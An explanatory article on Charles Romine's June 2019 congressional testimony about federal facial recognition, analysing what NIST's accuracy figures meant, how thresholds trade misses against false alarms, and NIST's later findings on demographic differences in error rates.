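# Charles Romine's June 2019 testimony to the House Oversight Committee on federal use of facial recognition

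## What was the June 2019 hearing, and why was NIST called to testify?

On 4 June 2019 Charles Romine, a laboratory director at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), testified to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform about federal use of facial recognition. This software compares the face in one photo with faces in others, either to confirm a person's claimed identity or to find out who they are. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) was using it to generate leads in criminal cases, and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, was testing it on travellers. NIST's role was to measure how often the software made errors.

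The hearing lasted almost three hours and was the committee's second on facial recognition in two weeks. At the first, on 22 May, a panel of experts covered both commercial and government uses; the June session dealt with federal agencies. Elijah Cummings, the Maryland Democrat who chaired the committee, opened the June hearing by saying he had concluded from the first that the technology was "evolving extremely rapidly without any real safeguards", according to the official transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). He later said it was not ready for prime time.

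Jim Jordan of Ohio, the senior Republican, agreed with him and remarked that this was unusual ("We fight a lot on this committee"). He objected mainly to the lack of consent. He said more than 20 states had let the FBI search their driver's licence photos, though no driver had signed a waiver and no state legislature had voted for it. The FBI's witness answered that federal law lets states disclose licence photos to law enforcement, and that the FBI's agreements with states rested on state laws already in force. She conceded that those laws predated face recognition, and that an elected official had signed the agreement only in Illinois. FCW's *Are federal facial recognition programs supported by existing law?* (2019) opened by reporting that members of both parties objected to agencies relying on decades-old statutes.

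In *Oversight Committee Held Bipartisan Hearing on Federal Agencies' Use of Facial Recognition* (2019), a summary published the same day, the House Oversight Committee's Democrats claimed strong bipartisan support for more transparency, which is a fair reading. There was less agreement about stopping the searches. Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican and former police officer, compared face recognition to licence plate readers and defended it as one more tool for investigators.

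### The agencies at the table

Kimberly Del Greco, a deputy assistant director in the FBI's Criminal Justice Information Services Division, described two programmes. One, the Interstate Photo System, is a searchable database of mugshots, each tied to an arrest and a set of fingerprints. Police submit a photo of an unknown person, called a *probe*, and the system returns between two and 50 possible matches, ranked by similarity. Under FBI policy, police must treat this *candidate list* as a lead and never as an identification. Del Greco reported 152,500 searches from fiscal year 2017 to April 2019.

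The FBI's other programme, the Facial Analysis, Comparison and Evaluation (FACE) Services Unit, works for the bureau's own agents. A field office with an open assessment or an active investigation sends the unit a photo. The unit searches the FBI's mugshots for a match and can also send the photo to other agencies. Twenty-one states ran such searches for the FBI in 2019, up from 18 two years earlier, and FCW lists the State and Defense departments as running them too. Each state searches its own system and sends back a list of candidates, which trained FBI examiners compare with the original photo.

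Because of this arrangement, Del Greco rejected the phrase "direct access" whenever a member used it. She was right about how the searches worked, but who ran them makes little difference to a driver whose licence photo appears on a candidate list.

The same confusion affected the argument over how many photos the FBI held. Carolyn Maloney, a New York Democrat, asked why the FBI had some 600 million photos of mostly innocent people, and Del Greco replied that its database held only mugshots. Figures from Gretta Goodwin of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, suggest that they were talking about different collections. Goodwin said the Interstate Photo System had 36 million criminal photos and 21 million civil ones, which Del Greco's description left out. She put the total at about 640 million across every collection that the FACE Services Unit could search or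 have searched. GAO's written testimony, *Face Recognition Technology* (2019), gives the total as more than 641 million. Most of these were civil photos from passports and driver's licences. The total counts photos, not people; as Jordan pointed out, the country had only about 330 million inhabitants.

Goodwin was there because GAO had audited the FBI's programmes in 2016 and five of its six recommendations were still open. Austin Gould, an assistant administrator at TSA, spoke for the newest user. TSA was running a pilot with Customs and Border Protection (CBP) for international passengers at Terminal F of Atlanta's airport. A camera photographed each traveller, and CBP's matching system compared the picture with stored photos of people travelling internationally. Gould expected a simpler check for the general public, though TSA had not yet tested it. A machine would compare the traveller's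 face with the photo on their identity document, and nothing would leave the checkpoint. Passengers could decline either check and show their documents to an officer.

Gould's two designs use different kinds of comparison, and the difference matters throughout Romine's testimony. Comparing a face with the photo on one document is *one-to-one verification*, which checks whether the two pictures show the same person. Searching for a face in a stored collection, called a *gallery*, is *one-to-many identification*, which checks whether the person is in the gallery and, if so, who it is. All of the FBI's searches were one-to-many.

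### Romine and the record of what he said

Romine ran NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. NIST is a measurement agency within the Commerce Department that develops tests and technical standards for industry and other agencies to use. It has worked on biometrics, the identification of people by physical traits such as fingerprints and faces, since the 1960s. Its Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) began in 2000 and evaluates software that developers submit voluntarily.

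The committee needed NIST's testimony because the two agencies using the technology relied on its results. Del Greco told members that the FBI had picked its next search algorithm from the FRVT. NIST was also advising CBP on algorithms, galleries and settings for the system that TSA's pilot used. Romine therefore testified as an independent tester, but his laboratory also gave technical advice to the agencies under scrutiny, and the FBI had supplied most of the photos for its tests.

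Romine and Del Greco had both appeared before the House Oversight Committee at a hearing on 22 March 2017, published as *Law Enforcement's Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2018). Republicans then controlled the committee, and its chairman, Jason Chaffetz, raised much the same worries about licence photos, missing privacy notices and possible racial bias.

Romine's 2019 testimony survives in three forms, some more reliable than others on particular points. His written statement, *Facial Recognition Technology*, is the most careful account of NIST's programmes and published findings. The transcript contains a shorter spoken version and his answers to members, some of which he gave without notes. The figure of 99.7 percent accuracy for the best algorithms comes from those answers and is in neither prepared text. After the hearing, Cummings and Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, sent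 further questions. NIST's *Questions for Charles H. Romine* (2019) contains the replies, known as answers for the record, which are short and precise and clarify what the 99.7 percent means, a point Romine had been unsure of when he testified.

### How NIST tests an algorithm

Any organisation in the world can enter an FRVT evaluation for free, but participation is voluntary, and by June 2019 Microsoft had submitted algorithms while Amazon had not. The developer trains the software on its own photos, which it does not disclose, and writes it to fit a programming interface that NIST specifies. It then sends NIST a compiled library, a file that a computer can run but that does not reveal how the software works. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018) call this a black-box test in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, the NIST report on which Romine's written statement drew. NIST sees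 only the inputs and outputs, so it cannot explain why an algorithm fails. Romine told members that a change in machine-learning methods lay behind recent gains, but added that he had learned this from developers and not from examining their code.

NIST then runs the library on its own computers, without training or adjusting it. Developers never get the test photos, so they cannot tune their software to them. The main set for the 2018 round held 26.6 million portrait-style photos, mostly mugshots, of 12.3 million people. The algorithm turns each gallery photo into a template, a numerical summary of the face in the developer's proprietary format. NIST built galleries of several sizes this way, from 640,000 to 12 million people.

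NIST then runs two kinds of searches, because a search can go wrong in two ways. In the main 2018 test, it ran 154,549 searches for people who were in the gallery, using a newer photo than the one stored there, and 331,254 for people who were not in the gallery. A good algorithm should find everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. NIST counts the failures, gives developers technical feedback, and publishes the error rates under each developer's name. The 2018 report covered 127 algorithms. NIST's one-to-one tests had run continuously since February 2017, and developers could enter a new version every four months. Four full-time employees did all this work, three running the tests and one looking after the computers.

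A small example shows what NIST counts. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, an update to the earlier report, illustrate a search of a gallery of named people that returns this candidate list:

| Rank | Candidate | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pat | 3.142 |
| 2 | Bob | 2.998 |
| 3 | Ben | 1.602 |
| 4 | Zeke | 0.707 |

If the probe really shows Bob, an investigator who reads down the list will find him second and may recognise him. But if the operator has set a *threshold* of 3, the system returns only candidates who score at least 3. It then returns only Pat and leaves out Bob, which is called a miss.

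If the probe instead shows a stranger who is not in the gallery, but the scores are the same, the system with a threshold of 3 still returns Pat, which is now a false alarm. With a threshold of 3.2, it would correctly return nobody, but it would also miss Pat when the probe really was Pat and the score was 3.142. For a given algorithm and set of photos, fewer false alarms generally mean more misses.

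NIST's formal definitions follow the example closely:

- Miss rate (false negative identification rate) = searches for people in the gallery where the right person falls outside the top *R* candidates or scores below the threshold *T*, divided by all searches for people in the gallery.
- False alarm rate (false positive identification rate) = searches for people not in the gallery that return at least one candidate at or above *T*, divided by all searches for people not in the gallery.

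NIST scores a miss if the software crashes or cannot find a face in the photo. The miss rate also depends on *R*, the number of candidates someone is willing to check. In the example, Bob is a miss if the reviewer looks only at the top name (*R* = 1) and a hit if the reviewer looks at two. Chaffetz told the House Oversight Committee in 2017 that in the FBI's own test, before it deployed its system, about one search in seven listed only innocent people although the target was in the database, a miss rate of roughly 14 percent.

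Grother and colleagues divide uses by which error matters more. In what they call *investigation*, detectives have a crime scene photo and time to study the results. The threshold is zero, so the system always returns a list of, say, 50 people, and a human reviewer decides whether any of them is the right one. Even a photo of someone who isn't in the database returns a full list, so the false alarm rate is 100 percent by design and only the miss rate measures the algorithm's performance.

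In *identification*, the software makes most of the decisions. A licensing office that receives tens of thousands of photos a day, and wants to catch people applying under a second name, cannot have staff review 50 candidates for each photo. It sets a high threshold so that most searches return nothing, and accepts that it will miss some of these applicants. A cruise ship that admits passengers by face also needs a high threshold, to keep out people without tickets. A one-to-one check at an airport compares the traveler with a single stored photo and also depends on whether the score clears a threshold.

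The FBI's programmes were investigative in this sense. When Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, asked what confidence level the bureau required, Del Greco insisted that its searches produced candidates, not matches. TSA's pilot was closer to identification because the system returned a match result to the officer at the checkpoint, so a single accuracy figure could not describe both agencies' uses.

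## What did the 99.7 percent accuracy figure mean?

Paul Gosar, an Arizona Republican, asked how accurately algorithms could match an image against a larger gallery, and Romine said the best were about 99.7 percent accurate. He then gave a range of 99 to 99.7 percent for the best and said some entrants had done significantly worse. The 99.7 percent figure accounts for misses, which were about 0.3 percent for the best algorithms, but not for false alarms.

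Romine's written statement to the House Oversight Committee had made almost the same claim in terms of failures. It said that the most accurate algorithms failed in about a quarter of one percent of searches on FBI mugshots, mostly because of injured faces or a long gap between the two photos.

### The gains since 2013

The written statement also reported "massive gains in accuracy" since NIST's 2013 test, and the evidence for this is good. Grother and colleagues ran the 2018 algorithms on the same photos and gallery of 1.6 million people that NIST used in 2013, so any change in the results had to come from the software. In 2013 the best algorithm, from the Japanese company NEC, failed to put the right person at the top of the list in 4.1 percent of searches. The best in 2018, from Microsoft, failed in 0.23 percent. For a reviewer who checks the top twenty candidates, the miss rate fell from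 2.9 to 0.15 percent.

Progress had been much slower before that. Between 2010 and 2013 NEC cut its misses by about 30 percent, and the other active developers cut theirs by around 10 percent. By 2018 at least 28 developers had an algorithm that beat the 2013 winner.

In its press release on the results, NIST (2018) said the software had become 20 times better at finding a matching photo. That is right for ranked lists. With a threshold that allows one false alarm per 1,000 searches, the lowest miss rate fell from 9.7 to 1.6 percent, a sixfold improvement. This improvement is still large, and it is more relevant to any system that acts without a person reading the list.

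Romine credited the gains to deep convolutional neural networks. These networks pass a photo through many layers of small filters. The early layers respond to edges and textures, and later layers combine these into larger patterns. Training on many photos of the same people in different conditions adjusts the filters until photos of one person produce similar templates and photos of different people produce dissimilar ones. Early research used photos of roughly 10,000 people, and developers later trained on about ten million. The resulting templates change much less with head angle, lighting and expression than those of older software.

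### Massie's question

Committee member Thomas Massie asked whether the 99.7 percent figure referred to false positives or to failures to recognise an actual match. Romine said he believed it was the false negative rate but would have to double-check. NIST confirmed this in its answers for the record. The 99.7 percent is a true positive identification rate, equivalent to a miss rate of 0.3 percent, and neither number measures false positives.

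So Romine had guessed correctly, but the distinction was lost later in the hearing. Katie Hill, a California Democrat, cited a press report that about 25,000 passengers a week passed through the Atlanta terminal with the TSA pilot. Even at 99 percent accuracy, she said, the system would inaccurately identify hundreds of them each week. If 99 percent is a hit rate, the system would fail to recognise about 250 travellers a week. The number it would mistake for somebody else can't be calculated from a hit rate.

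Massie also asked whether NIST had tested siblings. Romine said the most relevant data he had concerned twins, who did affect the results. Massie then said that the younger of his two sons could unlock the older one's phone every time by furrowing his eyebrows and changing the shape of his mouth. "That is zero percent," Massie said of the phone's accuracy. This was a false positive, the kind of error that the 99.7 percent figure leaves out. It proves little about the algorithms in NIST's searches, though, because a phone makes a one-to-one check and Massie granted that its software might be old.

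When Massie raised masks, make-up and siblings, Romine said these situations involved "intent to deceive". Massie asked whether he thought there was intent to deceive in the world. "I certainly do," Romine said, and Massie replied that this was exactly the worry at TSA.

NIST's own experiment had shown that the software can mistake one twin for the other even when neither intends it. Grother and colleagues added photos of one twin from each pair to a gallery of about 640,000 people and then searched for the other twin. A perfect algorithm would never have returned the enrolled twin. All five algorithms tested ranked that twin first in at least 99 percent of searches for identical twins and roughly two thirds of searches for fraternal twins. The fraternal twins the software told apart were mostly brother-sister pairs.

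A threshold doesn't reliably solve this. In their 2019 update, Grother and colleagues found that twins often scored above even a threshold that allows one false alarm per 1,000 searches. They estimated that there are hundreds of thousands of twins in the mugshot collection, assuming twins are arrested about as often as anyone else. A chart in the update also marks ordinary siblings as a source of false alarms, so Massie's sons were a fair example.

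### One algorithm at two settings

The results for Microsoft-4, one of the most accurate algorithms in the 2018 report, show how much the setting matters. The gallery holds one recent mugshot of each of 12 million people. The percentages below are NIST's, and the counts are those percentages multiplied by the number of searches in its test.

| Setting | Misses in 154,549 searches for people in the gallery | Searches that return someone, out of 331,254 for people not in the gallery |
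|---|---|---|
| Ranked list, reviewer checks the top name | 0.45% (about 700) | 100% (all 331,254) |
| Threshold set to allow one false alarm per 1,000 searches | 15.8% (about 24,400) | 0.1% (about 330) |

Both rows describe the same software and the same photos. In the first row, Microsoft-4 is 99.55 percent accurate in Romine's sense, but it also returns candidates for every stranger. In the second, it almost never returns candidates for a stranger, but it misses 35 times as many of the people it should find. Someone who hears "99.7 percent accurate" may well imagine software with both the first row's low miss rate and the second row's low false alarm rate. No algorithm came close to achieving both in the 2018 results for a gallery of this size.

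The misses rise because the right person often tops the list with a weak score. The photo may be poor, or the person may have aged, and a lookalike elsewhere in the gallery can score just as well. The size of the gallery makes this harder. Grother and colleagues give the arithmetic for a gallery of 26.1 million photos. Searching it for 331,254 strangers takes about 8.6 trillion comparisons. To hold false alarms to one search in 400, or 828 in all, the software can make only

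828 ÷ 8.6 trillion ≈ 1 error per 10 billion comparisons.

A one-to-one check at an airport makes a single comparison, so it can tolerate a far higher error rate per comparison.

Even the low false alarm rate in the second row can mislead, because it is a share of searches, not of alarms. Suppose an agency searches for 10,000 people, of whom 100 are in the gallery. At the strict threshold, Microsoft-4 would find about 84 of the 100 and raise about 10 false alarms among the other 9,900. Roughly one alarm in ten would be wrong, although the false alarm rate is still 0.1 percent. If most of the 10,000 were in the gallery, almost every alarm would be right.

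Similarity scores can be misread in the same way. Massie said a witness at an earlier hearing had told him about a sheriff's office that charged a man whom the software had matched with 70 percent confidence and passed over another matched at 90 percent. The higher score means that the software found the second man's face more similar, but not that there was a 90 percent chance he was the right man. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns against reading scores as probabilities of a match. Developers choose their own scales, some running from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000.

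### Differences between developers and photos

Harley Rouda, a California Democrat, pointed out that 99.7 percent described specific algorithms and asked about the rest. Romine said the range was broad and that he believed some were "about 60fold less accurate", including a research entry from a university. Sixty times a miss rate of 0.3 percent is 18 percent. Grother and colleagues report an even wider range, from a few tenths of one percent to more than 50 percent in a given scenario, so the highest rate was more than a hundred times the lowest.

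Romine told Gosar that NIST does not recommend specific algorithms to police and only supplies the data for an informed choice. NIST's report is blunter, calling some developers' algorithms "quite un-competitive" and saying nobody should deploy them. It also advises buyers to find out whether their current software predates the 2018 generation. The best choice depends on the setting. Microsoft-4 led the 2018 ranked-list results, but at the strict threshold it missed 15.8 percent of people, while an algorithm from the Chinese developer Yitu missed 12.4 percent and SIAT-1 missed 10.7 percent.

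Accuracy also falls as photos age, which matters particularly for an agency that keeps mugshots for decades. Grother and colleagues enrolled the earliest photo of 3.1 million adults and searched with photos taken up to 18 years later. Microsoft-4 failed to rank the right person first in 0.32 percent of searches when the photos were at most two years apart, and in 1.6 percent at the longest gaps. For an algorithm from Rank One, an American developer, the rate rose from 2.1 to 15.4 percent. At the strict threshold, even Microsoft-4's miss rate rose from 2.7 to 25.9 percent.

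Photo quality matters even more. The 2019 update compares mugshots with webcam pictures from detention centres and with what NIST calls *wild* images, taken by photojournalists and amateurs with no control over pose or lighting. The table gives the miss rates of two leading algorithms, first when a reviewer checks only the top name and then when a threshold allows one false alarm per 100 searches.

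| Photos | Microsoft-5, top name | Microsoft-5, threshold | NEC-3, top name | NEC-3, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshots | 0.3% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Webcam | 1.1% | 4.1% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Wild | 3.3% | 34.4% | 8.8% | 38.0% |

Romine said in his written statement that the failure rate he gave there applied to FBI mugshots, but he left this out of his answer to Gosar. The omission is important because police often have a much worse photo than a mugshot when they are trying to identify a suspect. The results for wild images don't directly estimate police performance, but they show how sharply accuracy can fall when photos are taken in uncontrolled conditions. The threshold for wild images is also ten times more lenient than the one in the Microsoft-4 example.

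### Do people and algorithms work better together?

Rouda also asked whether face recognition was an improvement on simply comparing photographs. Romine cited NIST's research on people. He said that combining two humans or two algorithms gives results not much better than either alone, but that a human and an algorithm together do "substantially better than either".

Romine was drawing on a 2018 study by P. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In a difficult test, they asked forensic face examiners, other specialists and untrained people to judge whether two photos showed the same person, and ran several algorithms on the same pairs. According to Romine's written statement, the examiners and other specialists beat the control groups, the best algorithm performed in the range of the best humans, and the most accurate results came only when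 humans and machines worked together.

The study supports Romine's main point, since one examiner combined with the best algorithm was more accurate than two examiners combined. But it contradicts his remark about two humans, because Phillips and colleagues found that averaging the judgments of several examiners was substantially more accurate than relying on individuals, and that it helped weaker examiners most. An agency that took Romine's answer literally might wrongly conclude that a second examiner adds little.

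Another problem with applying the study to the FBI is that Phillips and colleagues combined a person's rating with an algorithm's score produced independently, whereas an FBI examiner sees only the faces that an algorithm has already chosen as most similar to the probe. The examiner's errors and the algorithm's may therefore be related. When Rouda asked whether a criminal with a good disguise could get round the whole process, Del Greco cited Romine's answer and said that the system combined with a trained examiner gives a better response. That may be true, but the study did not test examiners working from candidate lists, and Grother and colleagues also excluded human error in reviewing such lists from their report.

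### The delayed update and later results

Romine told Gosar that NIST would publish its newest one-to-many results in June 2019. NIST had said in its 2018 report that they would appear in the first quarter of 2019. The update is dated 11 September 2019, and NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) also refers to it as the September report. Members therefore had to question Romine about results they could not look up.

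The 99.7 percent probably came from that unpublished work. The update's lowest miss rate for a gallery of 12 million people with one recent photo each is 0.31 percent, by NEC-2, which NEC had submitted in October 2018. The figure could also have come from the 2018 report, where Microsoft-4's miss rate falls from 0.45 percent to 0.27 percent once NIST leaves out mislabelled photos and others that did not belong in a test of frontal portraits. This corrected rate is also the most likely source for the "quarter of one percent" in the written statement.

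Romine had said that the new results suggested "substantial increases in accuracy across the board". That is fair compared with the 2010 and 2014 tests, but the results from June to October 2018 were more mixed. NEC's best ranked-list miss rate fell from 3.2 to 0.31 percent, and its miss rate at the strict threshold fell from 20 to 5.8 percent. Microsoft's ranked-list miss rate rose slightly, from 0.45 to 0.52 percent, and Yitu's stayed at 0.55 percent.

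NIST has since split the FRVT into two programmes, according to its *Face Technology Evaluations*, and recognition tests now come under the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). The FRTE's public results rank algorithms separately for candidate lists and for high thresholds, so a buyer can now see both kinds of accuracy that Romine's single figure conflated.

Mugshot miss rates have continued to fall, partly because the software improved and partly because the test photos changed. NIST (2021) removed profile views, tattoos of faces and other unsuitable pictures from the test, which lowered every algorithm's miss rate. Removing such pictures has a large effect when so few errors remain. The equivalent correction in the 2019 update lowered NEC-2's miss rate from 0.31 to 0.13 percent without any change to the software. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy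 highs in latest NIST test* reported a 99.88 percent hit rate, or a 0.12 percent miss rate, for the French company Idemia in the mugshot test with 12 million people enrolled. Some of the difference between that miss rate and Romine's 0.3 percent comes from the cleaner photos.

Progress on good photos may have slowed. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* (2025), Brendan Klare of the vendor ROC, formerly Rank One, compared the ten best algorithms from the previous three years with the ten best older ones. He found that mugshot accuracy was largely unchanged, but error rates had fallen by a factor of about 1.5 when the software compared visa photos with pictures from border crossings. His figures come from NIST's one-to-one tests, so they are only indirect evidence about searches. They fit the idea that mugshots have little room left for improvement and that most of the remaining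 gains are on harder photos.

The one-to-many rankings still change often. In NIST's update of 17 July 2025, the developer QazSmartVision led five categories, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*. NIST then closed its face tests until 8 September to upgrade its computers and add new sets of photos. By August 2026 Idemia led again. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced first place in all the mugshot categories, including the one with 12 million people, and in the visa-border test, which uses more difficult photos. The company said its errors in that test were more than 40 percent lower than those of its 2025 entry. The announcement gives no miss rate for either year, so the improvement can't be converted into a figure comparable with Romine's.

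## What did Romine say about bias, and what did NIST then find?

Romine told members that face recognition algorithms still performed differently depending on a person's race, sex and age, but that NIST did not yet know whether the differences were significant. In December 2019 NIST published a study showing that many of them were large. The largest differences were in false positives, which the 99.7 percent figure did not measure.

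Members of both parties raised bias at the hearing. Jordan said in his opening statement that the technology's mistakes fell disproportionately on African Americans. Gosar was the first to raise it with Romine, asking whether the people who build an algorithm can build bias into it. Romine agreed that algorithms "can have biases associated with them" and said that training determines how much. NIST could not confirm this with its black-box tests, because it doesn't see the training photos. His claim was plausible but incomplete, since cameras and lighting can also put some groups at a disadvantage.

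### Which study did Norton cite?

Eleanor Holmes Norton, the Democratic delegate for the District of Columbia, cited "a prominent study" that she said included an FBI expert. She said it found that leading algorithms, "like ones sold by Amazon and Microsoft and IBM", did worse on darker-skinned people, women and people aged 18 to 30 than on white men.

She seems to have merged two pieces of research. The FBI expert and the age group appear to come from *Face Recognition Performance: Role of Demographic Information*, a 2012 paper that Cummings entered into the record. That paper was too old to have tested the products those companies were selling in 2019. The three company names match the work of Joy Buolamwini, an MIT researcher and founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, who had testified two weeks earlier.

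Buolamwini's studies tested gender classifiers, a different kind of software. She told the House Oversight Committee on 22 May that the three companies' systems got the gender wrong for no more than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men but, in the worst case, for over 30 percent of darker-skinned women. A gender classifier puts one photo in a category, whereas a recognition algorithm compares two photos and scores how alike the faces are.

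In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, the study Romine had promised, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) object that the gender results are widely cited as evidence against face recognition. They still call those results a cautionary tale about how strongly a person's group can affect software that processes faces.

Romine did not point out the mix-up. He told Norton that demographic effects existed and that any finding depended on the study's date and the algorithms it tested. Norton then turned to the mugshots, in which African Americans are overrepresented. She asked Del Greco whether this, together with lower accuracy for darker-skinned people, could lead to false convictions. Del Greco did not answer directly but said the FBI audited the agencies using its system.

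### What did Romine tell Kelly and Gomez?

Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, asked about the report on demographic effects that NIST planned to publish in the autumn. Romine said preliminary data suggested that age, sex and race could affect performance, but NIST expected the rising accuracy of the best algorithms to be "diminishing that effect overall". When Kelly asked how NIST would ensure that no group suffered from lower accuracy, he said it could only publish the data because it was not a regulator.

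When Gomez asked about transgender people, Romine said NIST had not analysed accuracy for them and that he was not sure how it would obtain the data. The December study did not analyse accuracy for them either. In their main one-to-one tests, Grother and colleagues left out the few photos whose records did not list the person as male or female, and the remaining records did not show whether someone was transgender.

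Gomez also asked Del Greco whether the FBI trained its staff about bias in face recognition algorithms. "No, sir," she said, explaining that the system "doesn't look at skin tone and features" but performs a mathematical computation. This was a poor reason, because every algorithm NIST tests performs a mathematical computation, and most of those in the December study made more errors for some groups than others.

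### The "pale male" dataset

Buolamwini had told the committee that one NIST dataset, which she called "pale male," was 75 percent male and 80 percent lighter-skinned. She blamed poor choices of dataset for large companies' failure to notice how badly their products did on some groups. John Sarbanes, a Maryland Democrat, raised the most specific criticism of NIST itself when he quoted her and asked Romine how representative NIST's data were.

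A small calculation shows why she was worried. If sex and skin tone are independent in such a dataset, darker-skinned women make up 25 percent of 20 percent, or 5 percent of it. Suppose that a product fails on 35 percent of these women and on 1 percent of everyone else. Its overall error rate is then

0.05 × 35% + 0.95 × 1% = 2.7%.

A company that checks only the overall score would see a product that is 97.3 percent accurate.

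Romine first distinguished between the photos NIST releases, which let developers check whether their software is ready to submit, and the far larger collection it withholds. Buolamwini did not name her dataset, but as an outside researcher she presumably had access only to the released photos. Her percentages therefore probably did not apply to the mugshots behind Romine's accuracy figure.

He then conceded that NIST's data as a whole were "not representative of the population", but said NIST had enough data to measure the effects of race, age and sex. This is statistically sound, because the precision of a group's error rate depends on how many of its members NIST tests, not on their share of the collection. A group that makes up only 1 percent of a gallery of 12 million people still has 120,000 members. If NIST searched once for each of them and the software missed 0.3 percent, there would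 be about 360 misses, and chance alone would usually move the measured rate only between 0.27 and 0.33 percent. With 1,000 people, NIST would expect three misses, too few for a useful comparison.

Even with that answer, an overall figure such as 99.7 percent mainly reflects the people who are most common in the test. The answer also assumes that the test photos resemble those an agency will use. However many mugshots NIST has, testing on them can only show how software performs on mugshots, and NIST's later results gave a clear example of why this matters.

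Sarbanes pressed Romine for error rates by race and gender, and Romine gave no numbers. He said NIST could still detect differences despite "extraordinary advances" over the previous five years, but would not know whether the differences were significant until it finished its analysis.

Romine's statement was more cautious than NIST's published record. According to Grother and colleagues, NIST's regular one-to-one reports had shown large differences in false positives by sex, age and race since 2017, and researchers had known about the broad effects of age and sex since 2003. Cummings entered one of NIST's one-to-one reports into the record that day. Romine may have been thinking of one-to-many searches, for which nobody had yet published such results, but he did not say so.

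### The answers for the record

Cummings asked in writing why the demographic report was late. NIST blamed a lapse in federal funding from late December 2018 to late January 2019, and the addition of new sets of photos and more algorithms to the test. It still expected to publish in the autumn, and did so on 19 December, just before the season ended.

NIST also promised intersectional results, meaning error rates for groups defined by more than one trait, such as Black women, as well as for each trait separately. The report would not cover skin reflectance, which is how much light a person's skin reflects, because it is hard to estimate from ordinary photos. The best way to measure it is with a dedicated instrument when the photo is taken. NIST said it might be able to use photos of volunteers that the Department of Homeland Security had taken in a laboratory.

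The December study matched these answers. It reports results by race and sex together, but none by skin tone. Another reason Grother and colleagues give for omitting skin tone is that software that estimates it from a photo might work better for some groups than for others. The study therefore can't directly test Buolamwini's findings about skin type. It also can't test Norton's point about Amazon, because Amazon had not submitted an algorithm.

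### What NIST found in December 2019

Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. The photos came from four government collections: mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots had race labels. For the others, the researchers used country of birth instead. They limited that analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration, where country of birth is a reasonable stand-in for race.

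For the one-to-one tests, NIST set each algorithm's threshold by comparing 93 million pairs of mugshots of different people. In the main example, the software wrongly matched at most three pairs in 100,000 at that threshold. NIST then used the same threshold to compare about 442,000 application photos with a similar number of photos of other people, or 195 billion pairs in all. Since no pair showed the same person, every match was a false positive, and NIST could count these separately by country, sex and age.

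Keeping the threshold fixed matters because most real systems use one threshold for everyone. Most academic studies had instead compared miss rates at the same false positive rate for each group, which hides any difference in false positives.

False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten to more than a hundred. A hundredfold difference would mean, for example, wrongly matching three pairs in 1,000 instead of three in 100,000. Rates were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and generally lowest for those born in Eastern Europe. They were two to five times higher for women than for men, and also higher for children and the elderly. In the US mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates, and rates were also elevated for African Americans and Asians.

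Some algorithms developed in China were an exception, with low false positive rates for East Asian faces. This supports what Romine told Gosar about training, because Chinese developers probably train on more East Asian faces. But the evidence is indirect, and the researchers did not try to establish causes. In NIST's press release, Grother called the result "an encouraging sign" that more diverse training data might help.

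Misses varied much less between groups, usually by a factor of less than three, and did not always affect the same people. The table shows both errors for an algorithm from Imperial College London, one of the more accurate in the study, in one-to-one comparisons of mugshots. The false positives come from comparing pairs of different people of the same sex and race.

| Group | Fails to match two photos of the same person | Wrongly matches different people, per 100,000 pairs |
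|---|---|---|
| American Indian women | 1.70% | about 50 |
| Asian women | 1.43% | about 4 |
| Black women | 0.36% | about 2.5 |
| White women | 0.77% | 1 or fewer |
| American Indian men | 1.21% | about 25 |
| Asian men | 0.51% | about 1.6 |
| Black men | 0.21% | 1 or fewer |
| White men | 0.62% | 1 or fewer |

This algorithm fails to recognise Black women about half as often as white women, but it mistakes one Black woman for another at least 2.5 times as often as it does with white women. Norton's claim that the software is less accurate for Black people therefore holds for false positives among Black women, but not for misses in these mugshots.

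In photos taken at border crossings, miss rates were often highest for people born in Africa, whereas in the mugshots they were lowest for Black people. Grother and colleagues looked at the border photos and saw that darker-skinned faces were underexposed, often because of bright light behind the traveller. Police take mugshots under standards that NIST began developing for the FBI in the late 1990s, with both dark and light skin in mind.

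The weakness in Romine's answer to Sarbanes is that a larger collection of mugshots would not have revealed this problem. The comparison is imperfect because people born in Africa and Black people arrested in the United States are different populations, and the researchers had not ruled out that shorter gaps between photos partly explained the low miss rate in mugshots. The best algorithms also missed fewer than 1 percent of travellers from almost every country. But NIST used no internet or surveillance images, so the study provides little evidence about how algorithms perform on the poor photos that police often have.

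### One-to-many searches

The FBI's searches are one-to-many, and NIST had only mugshots for testing that kind of search. Grother and colleagues built three galleries of people aged 20 to 40. One held 800,000 Black men and 800,000 white men, another 800,000 white men and 800,000 white women, and the third 500,000 Black men and 500,000 Black women. They then searched each gallery for people who were in it and people who were not.

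Most algorithms missed Black men slightly less often than white men. The more serious result was that, at the same threshold, many algorithms produced about ten times as many false positives for Black women as for Black men. A false positive also matters more in a search, where it can put an innocent person under suspicion, than in a one-to-one check, where it mainly lets an impostor through.

Using equal numbers from each group shows how the algorithm behaves, but it doesn't account for Norton's point about who is in the FBI's gallery. The one-to-one tests showed that software more often confuses people of the same sex, age and country of birth. A gallery in which Black people are overrepresented therefore probably contains more lookalikes for an innocent Black person, which would add to any bias in the algorithm.

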